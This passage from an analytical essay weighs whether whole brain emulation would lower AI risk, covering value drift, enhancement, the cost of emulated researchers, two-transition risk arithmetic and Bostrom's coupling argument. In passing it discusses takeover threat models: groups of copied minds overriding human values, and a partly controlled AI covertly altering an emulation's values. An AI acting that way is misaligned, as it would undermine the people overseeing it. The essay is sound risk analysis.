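Eth also thinks a bad emulation would do less harm than a bad AI. Billions of human-level minds already exist, and none has taken over the world. The brain's messy design would also make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly, which would give people more time to stop it. These points are reassuring about a single emulation running at human speed, but less so about thousands of fast copies that share a plan.

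### Whether the values would survive

The case for emulations being safer depends on an emulation keeping the values of the person it was copied from. Slightly wrong plasticity rules might gradually change what it wants, even while it still sounded like that person. Eth argues that minor mistakes may be tolerable because brains cope well with small disturbances. But the evidence mostly shows that a disturbed brain keeps working, and an emulation could work well without keeping its values.

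*Superintelligence 27*, a study guide to a later chapter of Bostrom's book, raises the same worry that an emulation might need to be more accurate to inherit human values than to do useful work. A law firm would soon notice if an emulated lawyer forgot how to draft a contract, but it might take years to notice that she no longer minded deceiving clients. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicts that a cruder technology would come before accurate emulation and produce "a distorted human-ish mind".

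Modellers could add to the distortion by using machine learning to fill gaps. If they don't know how one kind of synapse changes over several hours, they might train an artificial network to stand in for it, rewarding the network whenever the whole emulation performs its tasks well. This training would favour any learning rule that worked, whether or not human brains use it. The emulation might match its original for half a minute, then drift from it as the substitute rule shaped what it learned. An essay that considers emulation research net harmful points out that engineers can measure usefulness much more easily than human likeness, so each gap they fill this way reduces the influence of the human starting point.

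Eth expects psychologists and psychiatrists to detect antisocial tendencies in emulations. Salamon adds that they could test an emulation, restart it and test it again. Slow changes would still take time to appear, since an emulation running at five times human speed would take two calendar years to live through ten. Developers can also restart and retest a trained AI. The 2026 memo on emulation and AI argues that developers can see more of what happens inside a language model than they could in an emulation, and will have put far more effort into making the language model safe. The advantage of an emulation is that the person it copies has a record of decades of good behaviour, but that record is weak evidence about the emulation if the scan or the model is inaccurate.

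### Power and enhancement

Even a perfect copy of a good person might behave badly if it had enough power. Salamon used a picture of marching soldiers to illustrate the drawback of human values. The record of someone who volunteers to be emulated shows how she behaved among people who could refuse, report or dismiss her. It is weaker evidence of how she would act as a thousand fast copies. She might also lose touch with ordinary people. If she ran at 1,000 times human speed, a friend's one-minute pause before answering a question would seem to her to last about 17 hours.

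Eth suggests choosing several people from different cultures, which would make the outcome depend less on one person's character. But it would not stop groups of loyal copies from overriding human values, the danger Shulman described. Eth also concedes that his argument about ethical volunteers may fail once emulations are cheap enough to compete for ordinary jobs, because employers would then choose whoever was most profitable.

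Unmodified emulations would probably fall behind trained AI, so some supporters hope to enhance them step by step until they are both superhuman and humane. Emulations would presumably refuse changes that would turn them into people they did not want to be, but they would first have to recognise such changes. Suppose each change to an emulation's brain has a 1% chance of damaging its values in a way that nobody notices. After 100 changes, the chance of at least one such error is

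1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Some ways of enhancing emulations would be riskier than others. An engineer who altered thousands of copies at random and kept those that did best on reasoning tests would have no reason to expect the selected copies to still be kind, because the tests did not measure kindness. The memo suggests that engineers would probably find changes to an emulated brain harder to interpret than changes to an AI whose design they control.

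### What copied safety researchers could do

Salamon imagines an arms race in which the leader is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader's emulations ran 1,000 times faster than humans, those four years would provide 4,000 years of research time. Today's chips allow five times human speed, which would provide only 20 years.

Twenty years is still a useful lead, but it would be expensive. At the end of 2026, 1% of the world's AI chips could support about 20 emulations. Running them would cost $7 billion a year and give 100 years of thought in total. For the same money, a government could hire 17,500 human experts for a year at $200 an hour. The memo concludes that human researchers and trained AI would both be much better value.

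Supporters can reply that 17,500 people can't always replace one person who has five years to think. If a proof takes one mathematician five years because each idea depends on the previous one, an emulation could finish it in one year and a large staff might not. This is a good reply where research depends on long chains of thought. Supporters can also object that cheap AI labour is no substitute if the reason for using emulations is that nobody trusts the AI, but human experts would then be the obvious alternative.

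Emulated researchers running at five times human speed would also have more time to think about each result, because a three-month AI training run would seem to them to last 15 months. Salamon expects the extra time to favour theoretical understanding over experiments on ever larger computers, which would probably make the resulting AI safer.

All of this assumes that rivals don't have emulations too. In the discussion of the 2011 workshop, one commenter argued that emulation would give extra research time to developers of dangerous AI as well as to safety researchers. Another answered that whoever dominated emulation would have little reason to rush into building AI, because AI would offer them little they didn't already have. Either could be right, depending on whether one group gets far enough ahead.

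Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. But slow computers would also limit the help emulations could give. Twenty emulations running at five times human speed are unlikely to seize a country or to transform AI safety. With computers fast enough for Salamon's 4,000 years, people would have little time to react if the emulations turned out badly.

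### Two transitions instead of one

Emulation would probably lead to further AI. Salamon calls it an unstable state because, if human researchers can design human-level AI, emulated researchers can do so faster. Unless something permanently stopped AI research, people would face two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to stronger AI. If trained AI came first and went well, it could help people manage emulation later, leaving only one major danger. Eth reads Bostrom as preferring AI first for this reason.

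Eth replies that emulations would make the second transition safer than if humans faced it alone. Emulations would be quicker and probably more capable than ordinary humans, and could give a new AI far more examples of human judgement to learn from. If they could not make the transition safe, ordinary humans would be even less likely to succeed. The study guide adds that stronger AI would be less of a shock to a world already full of fast emulations, and easier to control if the gap in ability were smaller.

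Let e be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, and s the chance that the later arrival of AI does, given that people survived the earlier transition. The total risk is then

1 − (1 − e)(1 − s).

The table applies this to invented figures.

| What comes first | Risk at the first transition | Risk at the second | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained AI | 20% | None | 20% |
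| Emulation | 5% | 12% | 16.4% |
| Emulation that helps less | 5% | 18% | 22.1% |
| Brain-inspired AI | 30% | None | 30% |

With these figures, emulations have to cut the risk from AI from 20% to below 15.8% to make up for the risk they bring themselves. If r is the risk when trained AI comes first, the general condition is

s < (r − e)/(1 − e).

Pessimists about AI therefore have more reason to favour emulation. The 2011 workshop put the chance of a good outcome at about 14% if AI built without emulation came first. If the other 86% is treated as catastrophe, emulations would only have to reduce the risk from AI to 85.3%. Yet the workshop advised against speeding up emulation research. Its deciding reason was that the research would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner and leave less time to prepare.

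The 5% estimate of the risk from emulation may be too low. According to the study guide, it isn't clear why the change to emulations would be slow, given that ability might jump abruptly. A slow change would have its own dangers, since several groups might gain similar power and compete.

### Whether the research would help AI first

Bostrom's coupling argument challenges the assumption, made in the comparison so far, that people can choose which technology comes first. He argues that people who aim for emulation may get brain-inspired AI instead, because brain-inspired AI requires only some of the knowledge that emulation does. He considers this kind of AI especially dangerous. In Eth's summary, it would be messier than AI that programmers design from scratch, which would make it harder to give it the values they choose, and it would lack the compassion that an accurate emulation inherits.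 Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls as an AI becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply once the resemblance is close enough to preserve human values.

The invented figures show how much this matters. Each time emulation research replaces trained AI with emulation, the risk falls by 3.6 percentage points, from 20% to 16.4%. Each time it leads to brain-inspired AI instead, the risk rises by 10 points. If f is the share of changed outcomes in which emulation comes first, the research reduces risk only if

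3.6 × f > 10 × (1 − f),

which requires f to be above 74%.

Bostrom and Eth compared brain-inspired AI with systems that programmers design and understand, but trained AI is already messy and hard to explain. If brain-inspired AI is only slightly more dangerous, say a 22% risk instead of 30%, f has to exceed only 36%. The coupling argument is therefore weaker than in 2014, though it still has force if brain research makes AI more capable without making it easier to control.

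The essay on net harm presents a harsher version. Its author expects researchers to learn to emulate parts of the brain long before the whole, and AI companies to use whatever works. Solving between about 5% and 95% of the problem would therefore be harmful, and only complete success would bring the benefit. A secret project could in theory avoid this, but the author doubts that it could do so much difficult science alone without leaks. Leaving out long-term plasticity would also protect the most dangerous knowledge, but the resulting frozen emulation would be about as useful as a language model, which people already have.

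The 2026 memo's estimate that $100 million of emulation research would bring AI forward by only about a day points the other way. Its author looked for major advances in AI that owed a strong debt to neuroscience and found only two, the original idea of a neural network and a design for image recognition from 1989. The author guesses that neuroscience now supplies about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant research. Multiplying the two gives

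0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021,

or about 0.8 days out of a year. The memo's low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The essay describes what would happen if a project got close to emulating a human, while the memo's average includes projects that would make little progress. If a project is unlikely to make a discovery that greatly helps AI, the same money is also unlikely to produce an emulation.

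Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg doubted that emulation research would help AI developers much, because modellers can copy a brain without understanding its algorithms. Their argument is most convincing for wiring maps, and the net-harm essay accepts that mapping connections might reduce risk overall. The argument is less convincing for plasticity rules, which AI developers might also want.

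Eth suggests developing tiny probes that record activity inside living neurons, as a way to advance emulation more than brain-inspired AI. He thinks emulation almost certainly needs such detail and brain-inspired AI probably doesn't, so better probes should help emulation more. The probes would also help brain-inspired AI somewhat, and he acknowledges that they would favour it over AI designed from scratch.

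### Emulation during a pause in AI development

Bostrom's analysis makes emulation research more attractive if emulation and AI are likely to arrive at about the same time, but current forecasts put them far apart. The memo concludes that emulations would arrive too late and cost too much to make AI safer unless governments paused AI development. Its author therefore asks how much $100 million spent now would help if there were a pause.

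The calculation assumes that the pause begins when AI is good enough to do most of the research, so that building an emulation takes T = 12 months. In each month there is a chance h that the pause collapses. The money makes the emulation ready Δ months earlier, which only helps if the pause would have collapsed during those months. The chance of that is approximately

h × Δ × e^(−hT).

The factor e^(−hT) is the chance that the pause lasts T months, and h × Δ is the chance that it then collapses within the time saved. The memo estimates Δ at 0.3 months, or about nine days. If human-level AI is five years away, the author expects that all earlier emulation research would save one month, and that $100 million would pay for 30% of that research.

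| Expected length of the pause | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Chance that saving 0.3 months makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.92% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.41% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.23% |

Extra speed is most useful when the expected pause is about as long as the time needed to build the emulation. If the pause is much shorter, the emulation will be late even with the extra speed, and if it is much longer, the emulation will be ready without it. Since the timing is unlikely to be ideal, the memo uses 0.3% instead of 0.92%.

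The author then puts the chance that there is a pause and that emulations are useful during it at 1%. If both conditions hold, having emulations before the pause ends is assumed to lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by 10 percentage points. The benefit of spending $100 million is therefore

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003,

or three chances in a million of preventing such a disaster.

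The expected length of the pause changes the result only about fivefold across the table. The 1% and the 0.3 months matter more because they are guesses that could each easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A supporter who thought a useful pause had a 10% chance, and that the money would save three months, would estimate a benefit about 100 times as large. That isn't absurd if the money went into slow experiments that AI could not speed up later.

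The building time of 12 months matters even more. If the pause began before AI could do most of the research, an emulation might take decades to build. If it took 40 years, even a pause expected to last 20 years would have only a 14% chance of lasting long enough. Salamon's talk mentions using a partly controlled AI to build the emulation instead. The AI's owners would then have to check that it had not altered the emulation's values, which would be hard for people who could not have built the emulation themselves.

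Extending the pause would help far more than building the emulation slightly sooner. Increasing the pause's expected length from 12 months to 24 would raise the chance of finishing in time from 37% to 61%, while finishing the emulation nine days sooner would raise it by less than one percentage point.

By the memo's own figures, the spending could also do more harm than good. The same $100 million would bring AI forward by about a day. If an extra year of preparation would lower existential risk by one percentage point, losing a day would raise it by about 27 in a million, nine times the benefit of having emulations sooner. The harm would outweigh the benefit unless a year of preparation lowered the risk by less than about 0.11 percentage points. But the author thinks the most likely contribution of neuroscience to AI progress is zero, in which case the spending would lose no preparation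 time and would still have a small benefit.
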